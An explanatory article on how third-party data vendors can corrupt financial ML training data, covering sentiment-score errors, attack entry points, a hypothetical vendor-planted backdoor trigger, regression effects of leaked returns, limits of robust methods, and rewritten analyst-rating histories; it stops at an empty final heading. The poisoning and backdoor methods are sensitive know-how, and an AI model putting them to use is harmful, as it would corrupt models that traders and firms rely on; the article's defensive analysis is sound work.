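# Data poisoning through third-party feature vendors

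## How bought data becomes a model feature, and where it can be corrupted

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of a machine-learning model's training data to make the model behave as the attacker wants or perform worse. In the standard example, an attacker adds bad examples to a training set. If a company buys some of its training data, false values can also reach it through the supplier, in a product the company pays for and trusts.

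Such a company buys features, which are the input variables of a model. Each feature is stored as a column in a table with one row per example. In a model that forecasts share prices, each row might represent one company on one day, with columns for the previous day's return, the trading volume and so on. A feature vendor is an outside firm that sells ready-made features, labels or scores that the buyer cannot fully recompute. Investors call much of this alternative data, meaning data that do not come from company accounts, filings or market prices. A typical product is the sentiment tag, a number or label showing how favourable a news item is to a named company. Banks also depend on outside suppliers. FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, lists market data, credit references and anti-money-laundering watchlists among the feeds that could carry poisoned data into a bank's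 models.

### One press release, from newswire to model

On 23 May 2012, the Dow Jones newswire carried a press release from SPS Commerce, a supply-chain software company, saying that the software company NetSuite had named it developer partner of the year. The news was about SPS, but RavenPack, a vendor that scores news for trading firms, also linked the story to NetSuite, with a positive sentiment and a relevance of 96 out of 100. *First to “Read” the News* (von Beschwitz, Keim and Massa, 2015) reproduces the record as an example of a vendor's mistake. RavenPack's next version, released in September 2012, gave the same story a relevance to NetSuite of 20.

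A user guide to a later version of the service (RavenPack, 2020) describes how text becomes a score. RavenPack collects documents from more than 22,000 sources, including paid newswires and websites, and converts them to a common format. Software then looks for names in the text and matches them against a database of short names, abbreviations, subsidiaries and security identifiers as they stood on the day of publication. Each company mentioned in a story gets its own record with a relevance score. A company that plays a key role in the first event of the headline scores 100, other companies in the headline usually score 90 or more, and a company that appears only in the body scores less.

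Next, RavenPack scores the event's sentiment from −1 to +1. The score covers more than 6,700 categories of event. Financial experts rated how good or bad each type of event usually is, and an algorithm places each story within the range they gave, so beating an earnings forecast by 70% scores higher than beating it by 1%. The strength of a separate composite score is based on how the share prices of about 100 large companies reacted to past news. The scores therefore depend on expert opinions and old market data that the subscriber doesn't see. Under normal load, the record leaves RavenPack's servers 250 to 600 milliseconds after the story comes in. RavenPack also sells the archive as monthly files going back to January 2000.

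Other feeds are similar. The London Stock Exchange Group (LSEG) sells the MarketPsych feed, which draws on more than 4,000 sources, covers over 130,000 companies, currencies and other entities, updates every 60 seconds and includes data back to 1998 (LSEG, 2026). Customers can get it through an API, by file transfer or in a cloud database.

The buyer loads the archive into its own database, matches each past score with how the share price moved afterwards, and trains a model on the combined data. It then connects the live feed to the model, which turns each new score into a forecast and perhaps an order.

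The same record can serve both uses, as the NetSuite tag shows. Suppose a buyer follows RavenPack's advice at the time and keeps only records with a relevance of 90 or more. On 23 May the tag passes the filter, the model forecasts a rise and the buyer purchases NetSuite shares. The buyer also stores the row. Later it fills in the last column, NetSuite's actual return, and the next retraining uses the row as an example of what follows good news. Nothing in the table marks it as a mistake. Had the relevance been 20, the filter would have kept the record out of the table.

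The row's effect on the new model depends on that last column. NetSuite's price jumped at once and partly fell back after about 30 seconds. To see whether this was typical, von Beschwitz and colleagues studied about 20,600 stories that RavenPack's older versions had wrongly scored as highly relevant. They compared stories from before April 2009, when the fast feed had no subscribers, with later ones. Once the feed was live, prices moved about half a basis point (0.005%) further in the direction of the tag within five seconds. Roughly the same amount seems to have reversed within two minutes, although that estimate was not statistically significant. If a buyer trains its model on five-second returns, the false tag looks correct because other subscribers traded on it. If the buyer trains on the next day's return, the row adds noise because the positive tag is unrelated to that return.

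One wrong row barely shifts a model, but many rows wrong in the same direction can shift it a good deal. In *When AI Meets Wall Street*, a survey of attacks on financial AI, Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue that constant retraining and the reuse of a model's outputs as later inputs let small corruptions persist.

### Four points of entry

The source text is the first place an attacker can interfere, and doing so requires no access to the vendor or the buyer. A trader can plant a false story and profit from the price move, as a short seller did in 2000 with a fake press release about Emulex, a maker of network equipment. A rival may only want a competing fund to lose money. Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2026) give the attacker this aim in *Adversarial News and Lost Profits*, their study of doctored headlines. Their attacker either writes the headline or intercepts it on its way from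 the publisher. They also allow for tampering at the vendor, but call it very unlikely.

The company that the data describes also has a motive to influence it, and can do so without breaking any law. *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) examined about 360,000 annual and quarterly reports that US-listed companies filed between 2003 and 2016. In 2011, Loughran and McDonald had published a list of words that are negative in a financial context, and many sentiment programs adopted it. Companies whose filings computers downloaded in bulk then cut back on those words, compared with companies that had few machine readers. They did not cut back in the same way on words that only an older, general-purpose dictionary counted as negative. The two groups had moved in parallel up to 2010, which makes it more likely that the list caused the change. In a later abstract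 of the work, Cao reported a stronger effect among companies that needed outside financing and among those with less to fear from lawsuits, as one would expect if the gain is cheaper capital and the risk is a claim that the company misled its investors.

A second way to corrupt the data is through the vendor's scoring model or the people who build it. *Sentiment Analytics Overview*, in The Handbook of News Analytics in Finance, says that for one of RavenPack's methods, financial experts tagged several thousand stories as positive, negative or neutral, and a classifier was trained to imitate them. An employee who changed enough of those tags would distort the scores that every subscriber receives. The employee could profit by skewing one company's scores and trading its shares before the customers do, and an outside trader could profit by bribing the employee. The potential profit is larger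 when the scores have a good track record. Von Beschwitz and colleagues found that the effect of RavenPack's scores on five-second returns in an industry almost doubled when the scores had recently predicted returns there one standard deviation better than average.

The third point is the stored history, which exists in at least two copies, the vendor's and the buyer's. Someone who can edit either copy can change years of training data at once, without sending any suspicious live scores. An insider at the buyer might do this out of a grudge or for a competitor's money. The vendor has a commercial temptation to do it, because customers usually run a backtest before they pay, simulating how a trading rule would have performed on past data. Scores that the vendor has adjusted with hindsight will do better in that test than the original scores did in the market.

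The last point where the data can be corrupted is the delivery channel. An intruder who steals a buyer's password or intercepts its connection can alter the values that buyer receives, while the vendor's own copy and every other subscriber's stay correct. A rival trading firm would gain most from this, since it would know in advance which false scores its competitor was about to act on. Delaying the data can also do damage. The time stamp in a RavenPack record gives the moment when the story reached RavenPack's servers, and RavenPack disclaims control over transmission after that. If someone held up a score for ten seconds, the buyer could detect the delay only if it kept its own log of arrival times.

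### Poisoning, input manipulation and backdoors

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy written for the US standards agency NIST, classifies attacks by the stage at which they act. Data poisoning happens during training, when an adversary inserts or modifies training examples. Input manipulation, which NIST calls evasion, happens afterwards, when an attacker corrupts what a finished model reads to make a prediction. The two are hard to separate in a bought feed. If a trader had planted the NetSuite tag for a quick profit, the act would have been input manipulation at 10:28, and the same tag would still have been in the buyer's table at the next retraining. Whether to call that poisoning depends on what the trader intended, but the resulting model is the same either way.

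A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker plants in a model during training and that appears only when a chosen signal, the trigger, is present. An insider at a vendor could pick days in the archive that came before large price rises and give the records for those days a combination of values that ordinary stories seldom produce, such as a relevance of 93 with a sentiment of exactly 0.37. A model trained on that archive may come to treat the combination as a strong signal to buy. It would behave normally in tests and daily use until the insider sent the same combination through the live feed. According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that need control of both the training data and the data the model reads later. A feature vendor normally supplies both. However, the insider would have limited knowledge of the target, because the vendor cannot see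 the buyer's other features, filters or choice of model.

The NIST definition refers to training examples, which are rows, but a vendor's false values usually affect one feature across many or all rows. This is called column-wise corruption. Zeng and colleagues put poisoned features, poisoned labels and poisoned examples in separate classes. The distinction affects an attacker's power, because someone who controls 1% of the rows can change everything in them, including labels, while someone who controls one column can change every example, but only through that variable.

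### Attack, bias, error and restatement

RavenPack's error in scoring NetSuite was unintentional. If an employee had taken a bribe to enter the 96, the buyer's table and the model trained on it would have been the same. Vassilev and colleagues exclude flaws that involve no adversary, such as inaccuracy, from their taxonomy. That is reasonable for a catalogue of attacks, but a buyer with a damaged model has to consider every cause, because what the buyer can do next depends on the cause.

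Bias is a consistent error in one direction that nobody introduced to harm the buyer. For example, RavenPack calibrated the strength of its composite score on about 100 large companies, so the score might fit small companies badly. A restatement is a vendor's change to values it has already delivered. Many restatements are open and well meant. For each new version of its scores, RavenPack recalculated the history back to February 2004. *Structure and Content of News Data*, in The Handbook of News Analytics in Finance, describes a similar practice at Thomson Reuters. When the logic behind its news scores changed, the company rescored the history from 2003 and sent it to clients, who could also test the "as-was" versions.

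Even an accurate correction can make a backtest misleading. In the restated history, the NetSuite record has a relevance of 20, so a backtest with the usual filter skips a trade that a real subscriber would have made on the day. This is look-ahead bias, which occurs when historical data contain information that wasn't available at the time they describe. Point-in-time data avoid this bias because they are stored exactly as they were on each past date. Problems arise when a vendor changes historical data without telling anyone, as happened with well-known databases of analysts' recommendations and of companies' environmental and social scores.

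| Cause of the false value | Intent | Likely legal consequence | How easily a buyer can find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious corruption | To profit, or to harm the model's owner | Fraud, market manipulation or computer crime, plus damages | Hard, since an attacker can keep values within their normal range |
| Bias | None to corrupt | Often none, unless the vendor misdescribed the product | Single values look plausible; a tilt shows only across many records |
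| Honest error | None | Mostly a matter for the contract, sometimes negligence | Easy for one record if the buyer can read the story |
| Restatement | Usually to improve the data, sometimes to flatter them | Depends largely on what the vendor disclosed | Easy with a saved copy of the old values, very hard without one |

### Why buyers rarely see the raw inputs

The SPS Commerce press release clearly has little to do with NetSuite, but most buyers of scores cannot read it to find that out. One obstacle is licensing, because publishers own the text and a vendor's right to process an article does not automatically include a right to pass it on. LSEG's news service alone combines material from more than 130 outside newswires and exchanges, and LSEG forbids its customers to redistribute its content without written consent.

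RavenPack describes its event categories in detail but keeps secret the thousands of language templates that detect the events, the software that matches names, and the formula that turns a company's position in the text into a relevance score. The obvious reason is to keep them from competitors. Secrecy also gives some protection against manipulation, judging by how companies behaved after Loughran and McDonald published their word list, but it means customers can't see these details either.

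Recomputing a feed is too expensive for most buyers, who bought it to avoid that work. LSEG processes over two million articles and posts a day. To recompute such a feed, a buyer would need licences to the same sources, a record of more than twenty years of changes to company names and tickers, and the scoring method, which the buyer does not have.

Some vendors supply material for spot checks. RavenPack's records include a story identifier, a source and a time. WRDS, the University of Pennsylvania's research data service, distributes a package of the data that includes a list of sources with a trustworthiness rating for each. A buyer that also subscribes to the Dow Jones newswire could use the source and time to find the SPS Commerce release and notice the mistake.

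## What a corrupted feature does to a trained model

When a whole column of vendor scores contains errors, the damage to the model depends less on the size of the errors than on whether they are related to the outcome the model learns to predict. A regression with a single feature is enough to show this.

### Two mild errors

Suppose that the return on a share after a day's news is

r = 0.1s + e

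where s is the true sentiment of the news and e is everything else that moves the price. Both have a mean of zero and a variance of 1, and they are independent of each other. The variance of the return is then 0.1² + 1 = 1.01. Sentiment contributes 0.01 of that, so R-squared, the share of the variance that the model explains, is 0.01/1.01 = 0.0099, or about 1%. Such low figures are normal for share returns, and a fund that trades many shares can still profit from them.

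The buyer doesn't know the coefficient of 0.1 and estimates it by least squares, which fits the straight line with the smallest sum of squared errors. Given a long enough history, the slope of that line equals the covariance of the return and the score, divided by the variance of the score. With true scores this is 0.1/1 = 0.1. Now suppose the vendor delivers a corrupted score s′ in place of s.

The simplest corruption is a constant c added to every score, perhaps because the vendor's software rates all news slightly too high. The covariance and the variance don't change, so the slope is still 0.1. The intercept, a fixed amount added to every forecast, moves to −0.1c and cancels the shift. The forecasts are unaffected if the live scores have the same shift. If the vendor shifted only the history, every live forecast is too low by 0.1c. With c = 1, which is one standard deviation of the score,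 this error is as large as the typical signal, and R-squared on live data falls to zero. A fund that only ranks companies would be unaffected, because all the forecasts fall by the same amount.

Random errors also do limited harm. If they have variance v and are unrelated to sentiment or returns, the covariance stays at 0.1 while the variance of the score grows to 1 + v. The slope shrinks to 0.1/(1 + v), an effect called attenuation. With v = 1, half of the score's variance is error, the slope is 0.05 and R-squared in the history is 0.0050. The smaller slope is correct for a noisy feed, but it is too small if the vendor later cleans up the live scores. The forecast errors are then 0.05s + e, with a variance of 1.0025, which leaves an R-squared of 1 − 1.0025/1.01 = 0.0074, three quarters of what a correctly trained model would achieve.

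### A trace of the future

Errors that depend on the return are far more harmful. An archive describes days whose returns everybody knows by now, so whoever edits it can nudge each score towards what happened next. Let

s′ = s + 0.1e

Since e = r − 0.1s, this is the same as s′ = 0.99s + 0.1r. The edited score is nearly all sentiment, with a little of the later return mixed in. An employee who re-tags old stories and remembers how the shares reacted could cause this unintentionally. So could a vendor that tunes its scoring formula on past prices and then rescores the same years.

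The effect on the buyer's regression follows in four steps:

1. The variance of the edited score is 1 + 0.1² = 1.01. Its covariance with the true score is 1, so the correlation between the two is 1/√1.01 = 0.995.
2. The covariance of the edited score with the return is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. Half of it comes from the real link between sentiment and returns, and half from the leak.
3. The fitted slope is 0.2/1.01 = 0.198, almost twice the true value.
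4. R-squared in the backtest is the squared covariance divided by both variances, 0.2²/(1.01 × 1.01) = 0.039, about four times the honest figure.

In live use the vendor cannot mix in returns that haven't happened yet, so suppose the live scores are uncorrupted. The model multiplies each score s by 0.198 instead of 0.1. Its forecast error is (0.1 − 0.198)s + e, which has a variance of 0.098² + 1 ≈ 1.0096. R-squared is therefore 1 − 1.0096/1.01, or about 0.0004, so the model is barely better than a forecast of zero every day.

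The forecasts still have the right sign, but they are almost twice as large as they should be. A fund that sets its positions in proportion to them would earn about twice the average profit of a fund using a correctly trained model, with nearly four times the variance. The fund would also need time to notice the error, because with uncorrupted live scores, the gap between a slope of 0.198 and one of 0.1 reaches two standard errors only after about 400 independent observations, or well over a year of daily data for one share.

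A leak this small can have this effect because the real signal is also small. Finance is unusually exposed because even its best features predict little. If sentiment instead explained half of the variance of returns, as in r = s + e, the same leak would raise the slope from 1 to only 1.089 and lower the live R-squared from 0.500 to 0.496.

A vendor that wants to sell its archive has a reason to leak in the positive direction, since that improves the backtest. A saboteur would reverse the sign. With s′ = s − 0.1e, the covariance with the return is 0.1 − 0.1 = 0, and the buyer concludes that sentiment is worthless. With s′ = s − 0.2e, the slope becomes negative and the model sells on good news. That model's backtest R-squared is 0.0095, nearly the same as with uncorrupted data, so only the sign of the slope would reveal the tampering. The buyer would see the sign at once in a one-feature regression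 but might miss it in a model with hundreds of interacting features.

| Scores in the vendor's history | Correlation with true scores | Fitted slope | R-squared in backtest | R-squared on honest live scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True scores, s | 1.000 | 0.100 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 |
| Constant shift, s + 1 | 1.000 | 0.100 | 0.0099 | 0.0000 |
| Independent noise, variance 1 | 0.707 | 0.050 | 0.0050 | 0.0074 |
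| s + 0.05e | 0.999 | 0.150 | 0.0222 | 0.0075 |
| s + 0.1e | 0.995 | 0.198 | 0.0392 | 0.0004 |
| s + 0.2e | 0.981 | 0.288 | 0.0857 | −0.0253 |
| s − 0.1e | 0.995 | 0.000 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 |
| s − 0.2e | 0.981 | −0.096 | 0.0095 | −0.0282 |

A negative R-squared means that the forecasts are worse than always forecasting zero. Correlation with the true scores is a poor guide to the harm. Noise that lowers it to 0.707 leaves the model useful, but a leak that lowers it only to 0.981 makes the R-squared negative. Real restatements, such as those of analysts' recommendations, do not follow such a simple formula, but the arithmetic applies to any edit correlated with later returns.

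### Why discarding bad rows does not help

Most statistical methods for fitting models to data with errors assume that the errors are in a minority of rows. Least trimmed squares, for example, looks for the line that best fits a chosen share of the rows, often about half, and ignores the others. It can tolerate arbitrary errors in nearly half of the rows if the rest are clean.

Errors in single cells quickly break the assumption that most rows are clean, as Raymaekers and Rousseeuw (2023) explain in *Challenges of cellwise outliers*. If every cell has an independent chance ε of being wrong and a row has d cells, the chance that a row contains at least one wrong cell is 1 − (1 − ε)^d. With 100 features and 1% of cells corrupted, this is 1 − 0.99^100 = 0.63, so 63% of the rows contain an error and no clean majority is left to fit. At the same error rate, 69 features are enough to corrupt more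 than half of the rows, according to Loh and Tan (2015) in *High-dimensional robust precision matrix estimation*.

A vendor that supplies one column out of 100 controls 1% of the table's cells, the same share as an attacker who controls 1% of the rows. The vendor can do more with those cells because editing the column can change every row.

A wrong value affects more of the data in a time-series model because the model uses each value several times. Raymaekers and Rousseeuw simulated a series of 1,000 values in which each value depends on the previous three, with weights of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.2. They then replaced every seventh value with 10, which made 14% of the values wrong. Each wrong value appeared in up to four rows of the regression table, once as the outcome and three times as a past value, so 57% of the rows contained an error. Least trimmed squares estimated the weights as 0.73, 0.02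 and 0.01. A method designed for errors in single cells estimated them as 0.52, 0.21 and 0.17.

Trimming fails against the leak in the sentiment scores even without this effect, because it removes rows that fit the model badly and the leak makes rows fit better. The errors left after fitting have a variance of 0.97 in the edited history and 1.00 in the unedited one, so the corrupted data look cleaner by this measure.

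Automatic feature selection, in which an algorithm decides which columns a model keeps, is also vulnerable. Werner (2022), in *Trimming Stability Selection increases variable selection robustness*, proves that an attacker who can overwrite all the relevant columns defeats every selection algorithm, robust or not. If one feature in 100 is relevant, the attacker only has to overwrite 1% of the feature cells. A column of zeros would be obvious, so Werner suggests disguising the attack with an average value plus random noise. The attacker must know which columns are relevant, because a random choice would usually miss them. A feature vendor has an advantage over an attacker choosing at random, because it knows the buyer thought the column worth paying for, although it can't see how much weight the model gives it. A sensor that is faulty throughout a study can corrupt a column in the same way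 by accident.

### What cell-level methods guarantee

Methods designed for errors in single cells have guarantees that hold only when a limited fraction of each column is bad, so they don't cover a vendor that has edited its entire column. Raymaekers and Rousseeuw measure robustness by the smallest fraction of cells per column that an adversary must replace to push an estimate arbitrarily far from its original value. For regression, they prove that this fraction is at most about 1/(p + 1), where p is the number of features, for any method that meets a natural-looking condition, which is that it must return the line or plane when all the data lie exactly on one. With 100 features, that is about 1% of the cells in each column. Methods that give up such conditions can do better, and one estimator of the covariances between columns can tolerate bad values in almost half the cells of every column.

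Loh and Tan show that the error in certain robust estimates of how features depend on each other grows only in proportion to the fraction of corrupted cells. This is reassuring for scattered mistakes, but their model assumes that corruption affects each cell independently and does not depend on the true values, and a leak of future returns breaks both assumptions.

Liu, Park and colleagues (2021), in *On Robust Mean Estimation under Coordinate-level Corruption*, consider an adversary who is closer to a vendor. They study estimating the average of every column, a simpler task than regression. Their stronger adversary can corrupt a fraction α of the table's cells and choose which ones. In a table with d columns, α = 1/d is enough to overwrite an entire column. If the columns are unrelated, no method can then estimate that column's average.

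Redundancy between columns changes this result. Liu and colleagues assume that exact linear relations link the columns, and they define m as the smallest number of columns whose removal loses information that the others cannot restore. For example, m is 1 if the columns are unrelated and 3 if the table consists of three copies of the same score. For normally distributed data, the smallest error that any method can guarantee is proportional to αd/m, so redundancy reduces the error an adversary can force by a factor of m.

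The same number, m, determines what a buyer can repair. The buyer can recover the missing cells in a row as long as fewer than m are missing. If the adversary has replaced values instead, the buyer can correct them as long as fewer than m/2 are wrong. For example, when two copies of a score disagree, the buyer knows that one is wrong but not which. With a third copy, the buyer can take the majority value.

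These results help the buyer of a feature only if the buyer already knows the relations between the columns. If the buyer must learn them from the same table, and the adversary can hide a whole column, the buyer cannot recover anything in that column. Even when the relations are known, finding replaced values is NP-hard in general, so no known efficient method works in every case. Liu and colleagues offer a randomised algorithm with a weaker guarantee. Their experiments on real data cover only missing values, which are easier to handle because a gap in the table shows where the damage is.

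### When a second score helps, and when it makes things worse

Scores from different vendors are similar but not identical. Suppose the buyer adds a second, honest score t = s + w, where w is independent noise with variance 0.25. This score has a correlation of 0.89 with true sentiment.

If the first vendor's errors are random noise with a variance of 1, including the second score restores most of the lost predictive power. The regression weights the second score four times as heavily as the first, and R-squared rises from 0.0050 to 0.0083, compared with 0.0099 with uncorrupted data.

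With the leaked history s′ = s + 0.1e, the opposite happens. Least squares finds the two weights b₁ (on s′) and b₂ (on t) by solving

1.01b₁ + b₂ = 0.2

b₁ + 1.25b₂ = 0.1

The solution is b₁ = 0.571 and b₂ = −0.377. In honest data the second score would get a weight of zero, because it adds nothing to the true sentiment. Here it gets a large negative weight, because subtracting it from s′ removes much of the sentiment, so the future return makes up more of what is left. R-squared in the backtest rises to 0.076, almost double its value with the leaked feature alone. On honest live scores it falls to −0.034, since the model now trades mostly on the difference between the two vendors' scores, which predicts nothing. Adding good features to a leaked one can therefore improve the backtest while making the model worse in live trading.

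The second score is more helpful as a check than as an input, though not for every kind of error. Detect Deviating Cells, an algorithm that Raymaekers and Rousseeuw describe, predicts each cell from the columns correlated with it and flags cells that lie far from their predictions. It would catch a strongly positive score on a story that several other vendors rated as neutral, but it would miss the leak, which raises the standard deviation of scores around a prediction based on t only from 0.447 for honest scores to 0.458. To detect the leak, the buyer must also use the returns. The difference between two honest scores should be unrelated to the share's later return, whereas s′ − t has a correlation of about 0.2 with it.

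### Experiments on financial models

Published attacks on financial models mostly assume that the attacker has a different kind of access from a feature vendor. An early example, *Data Poisoning Attacks against Autoregressive Models* (Alfeld, Zhu and Barford, 2016), describes a market participant, Alice, who misreports past values to mislead a forecaster, Bob. Bob's model forecasts a series as a weighted sum of its own recent values, then uses each forecast as a past value to produce the next. In the paper's small example, the weights are 0.5 on the latest value and −0.6 on the one before. If Monday's value is 1 and Tuesday's is 2, the forecast is 0.5 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.4 for Wednesday, −1 for Thursday and −0.74 for Friday. If Alice reports 2.1 for Tuesday, Wednesday's forecast rises by 0.05 and Thursday's falls by 0.035. Every forecast is a linear function of the reported values, so Alice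 can use standard optimisation software to find the changes that bring Bob's forecasts closest to any path she wants.

Alfeld and colleagues tested attacks on a model that used five past values to forecast the next ten days of US natural-gas prices, using data from 2014. One attacker wanted the forecast to spike by 0.15, in the units of the price, on the fifth and tenth days, and the other wanted dips of the same size. Each could add a total of 0.1 to the past values but could not lower any of them. The first attacker produced both spikes. The second was fairly successful with the later dip but failed with the earlier one, largely because it could not lower values.

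Despite the paper's title, this is input manipulation in the usual sense, because Bob's model is already trained and Alice changes only its inputs. She also knows the model, whereas a data vendor has full control over the past values it reports but doesn't normally know the buyer's weights. Alfeld and colleagues point out that an attacker can work out the weights of such a simple model from a run of its forecasts, but a trading firm has good reason to keep its forecasts private. *Optimal Attack Against Autoregressive Models by Manipulating the Environment* (Chen and Zhu, 2020) drops the assumption that the attacker knows the model, and has the attacker first estimate how it behaves. Newer work still concentrates on inputs. For example, *Targeted Manipulation* (Luszczynski, 2025) introduces two attacks that modify the input data of a financial forecasting model.

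Gallagher, Pitropakis and colleagues (2022) corrupted training data in *Investigating machine learning attacks on financial time series models*. They used daily prices of Google shares from 2006 to 2018 and trained a small neural network on the years up to 2014. The network took 30 days of price changes as input and was trained to give a buy or sell signal based on the price two weeks later. To poison the training data, they first trained a network on the clean data and calculated the simulated trading profit for every 30-day window in it. They then swapped the buy and sell labels on the least profitable 10% of windows and trained a new network on the result.

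In a trading simulation, the clean network ended with a profit of $2,748 and the poisoned one with a loss of $915. Cross-entropy, an error measure that heavily penalizes confident mistakes, rose from 2.65 to 5.8. Accuracy fell only slightly, which Gallagher and colleagues suggest is because it counts every prediction equally, while profit depends on how much money each prediction makes or loses. A buyer that monitors only accuracy could miss such an attack.

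The size of the effect is uncertain. The experiment covers one share and compares one clean network with one poisoned network. Another network trained on clean data in the same paper had a cross-entropy of 4.95, compared with 2.65 for the first, and Gallagher and colleagues attribute the difference to the random starting weights. If random starting weights alone can change cross-entropy by 2.3, the increase of 3.15 after poisoning is weaker evidence than it seems.

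This attacker needs a trained model to rank the windows and must be able to change the labels. A sentiment vendor could build a substitute model from public prices, but it couldn't change the labels, because the buyer calculates returns from market data. A vendor of price histories could change them, as could a firm that sells ready-made labels such as fraud or default flags. A sentiment vendor can still get a similar result by altering its own scores. Moving them against the known return, as in s − 0.2e, teaches a model to trade in the wrong direction.

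The attacker in the third experiment needs no knowledge of the model. In *Detecting and Preventing Data Poisoning Attacks on AI Models*, Kure, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) took a million insurance claims labelled as fraudulent or legitimate, flipped 5% of the labels at random and trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. They report that the share of frauds caught fell from 88% to 47% and accuracy from 97.2% to 74.5%, while the share of legitimate claims wrongly flagged rose from 0.5% to 2.8%.

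These figures cannot all be right. Accuracy is an average of the share of frauds caught and the share of legitimate claims passed, weighted by how common each type of claim is. If p is the proportion of fraudulent claims in the test data, the clean results require 0.972 = 0.88p + 0.995(1 − p), which gives p = 20%. The poisoned results require 0.745 = 0.47p + 0.972(1 − p), which gives p = 45%. Also flipping 5% of the test labels would only raise the proportion from 20% to 23%. The clean model's reported precision, the share of its fraud alarms that were correct, implies a third proportion, about 2%.

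Random label flips can still do serious damage when fraud is rare. If 2% of claims are fraudulent and a vendor mislabels 5% of all claims, legitimate claims marked as fraud make up 4.9% of the data, and correctly marked frauds only 1.9%. So the direction of the result is plausible, but its size is not reliable. The survey by Zeng and colleagues treats the fall from 88% to 47% as confirmation that random flipping can do as much harm as a carefully targeted attack, but these figures are not strong enough to support that conclusion. A vendor could easily carry out this attack if it supplies fraud labels, but not if it supplies only features.

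Zeng and colleagues survey seventeen types of attack on financial AI. Among the three kinds of data poisoning, they give the highest priority to attacks on whole training examples, which include backdoors, partly because attacks on labels and features require access to data upstream of the model. That access is hard for an outside hacker to get, but a feature vendor already has it because it supplies the upstream data.

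The survey also shows how little research has tested attacks from the vendor's position. Under feature poisoning, it discusses two attacks in detail. The first, by Alfeld and colleagues, leaves the training data unchanged and has a budget of 0.1 price units, which the survey reports as 10%. The second, Sonic, disrupts clustering algorithms, and its developers tested it on images and text. Neither experiment corrupts a column in a financial model's training table.

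## Vendor histories rewritten after sale: I/B/E/S recommendations and Refinitiv ESG scores

Vendors, however, have changed large parts of such tables after selling them, often for ordinary reasons. In *Backtest your portfolio performance*, LSEG explains that restated figures overwrite the old ones in standard datasets, which causes look-ahead bias in backtests. Overwriting also removes the evidence of the change. Two research teams could measure its effect because they had copies of the same history from different dates.

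### Seven copies of one history

I/B/E/S, the Institutional Brokers Estimate System, is a database of forecasts and recommendations by analysts at brokerage firms. In the 2000s it belonged to the data vendor Thomson Financial. It includes analysts' ratings of US-listed companies since October 1993. Each of these records gives the broker, the analyst, the company, the date and the rating, from 1 (strong buy) to 5 (strong sell). According to *Are Some Stock Analysts Rewriting History?* (2007), fund managers and academics used the database, regulators searched it for questionable activity, and the Wall Street Journal drew on it for an annual list of the best analysts. A trading model could use the rating, a change in the rating or the analyst's track record as a feature.

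Ljungqvist, Malloy and Marston, in *Rewriting History* (2009), compared seven downloads of Thomson's whole ratings history, made roughly once a year between 2000 and 2007. They matched the records in each pair of successive downloads by broker, company and date, using only the period that both covered. Between 1.6% and 21.7% of the records had changed by the next download, though the two sets would have been identical if Thomson had not altered past records.

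They counted four kinds of change. There were 15,828 alterations, where the same record has a different rating on the later tape; 131,413 deletions, where a record disappeared; and 74,214 additions, where a record with an old date first appeared on the later tape. In another 23,828 cases, which they call anonymizations, the record remained but lost the analyst's name.

| Tapes compared | Changed, as share of earlier tape | Altered | Deleted | Added | Names removed | Average rating of changed records, earlier tape | Same, later tape |
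|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 and 2001 | 10.8% | 2,241 | 13,049 | 8,647 | 179 | 2.28 | 2.41 |
| 2001 and 2002 | 8.4% | 493 | 13,302 | 8,661 | 17 | 2.28 | 2.08 |
| 2002 and 2003 | 13.1% | 8,973 | 4,318 | 18,471 | 5,000 | 1.98 | 2.28 |
| 2003 and 2004 | 17.4% | 2,411 | 3,965 | 33,335 | 18,059 | 2.17 | 2.70 |
| 2004 and 2005 | 21.7% | 1,589 | 92,244 | 3,208 | 541 | 2.89 | 1.78 |
| 2005 and 2007 | 1.6% | 121 | 4,535 | 1,892 | 32 | 2.15 | 2.36 |

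The average rating of the affected records moved every time, towards "sell" in four cases and towards "buy" in two, whereas random errors would have left it about the same. On every tape, bold ratings, which differed from the recent consensus by at least one notch, made up a larger share of the changed records than of the whole database. Analysts whom Institutional Investor magazine had ranked as stars also had more than their share of changes on the 2000 and 2001 tapes, but on the next three tapes the changes fell disproportionately on unranked analysts. A comparison of star analysts with the rest could therefore depend on when the user had downloaded the data.

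These comparisons show that the history was unstable, but not which version was right. For a benchmark, Ljungqvist and colleagues took the 2007 tape, which Thomson had cleaned, and reversed the changes that brokers had asked Thomson to make to their past ratings. Between 10% (2005) and 30% (2004) of the records on the earlier tapes differed from this corrected tape.

### The effect on backtests

Many trading models use changes in ratings, so one missing record can corrupt two signals. Suppose a broker rated a share "buy" in January, "hold" in March and "buy" again in June. If the March record is missing, the downgrade disappears and the June upgrade looks like a repeat of the January rating. Compared with the corrected tape, 2.7% of such signals were different on the 2005 tape and 23.6% on the 2004 tape.

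In the three days around an upgrade, share prices rose by an average of 3.02% on the corrected 2007 tape, but only 2.30% on the 2004 tape. Around downgrades, they fell by 4.72% and 3.79% respectively. The 2004 tape had about 24,000 more upgrades and 23,000 more downgrades. Combining the average returns with the number of signals on each tape suggests that the extra upgrades had an average return of about 0.3%, and the extra downgrades about −0.3%. The market had barely reacted to these extra signals, so they diluted the real ones, much as random noise shrinks a regression slope. A fund that backtested on the 2004 tape would have underestimated the value of following analysts, particularly for the period after the technology bubble burst in March 2000.

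Other backtests also came out too favourable. One strategy buys the shares whose average rating has improved most and bets against those whose rating has worsened most. For the years before 2001, it looked 7.1% to 7.8% more profitable on the 2003, 2004 and 2005 tapes than on the corrected one. From 2001 onwards, the 2002 tape overstated its profit by 17.3%. Ljungqvist and colleagues also found on every tape that analysts whose picks did well in one half-year tended to do well in the next, but the 2002 tape exaggerated the gap between the best and worst analysts by 20.5%.

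The direction of all three findings generally held up. Prices rose on upgrades and fell on downgrades, following the consensus was profitable before trading costs, and good analysts tended to stay good. Ljungqvist and colleagues neither picked the tests most likely to fail nor tried every possible test, so other results that rely on I/B/E/S could be more fragile. The right direction may be enough for an academic, but a fund also has to cover its trading costs, so an error of 17% in the expected profit may decide whether a strategy is worth running.

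### Thomson's explanations

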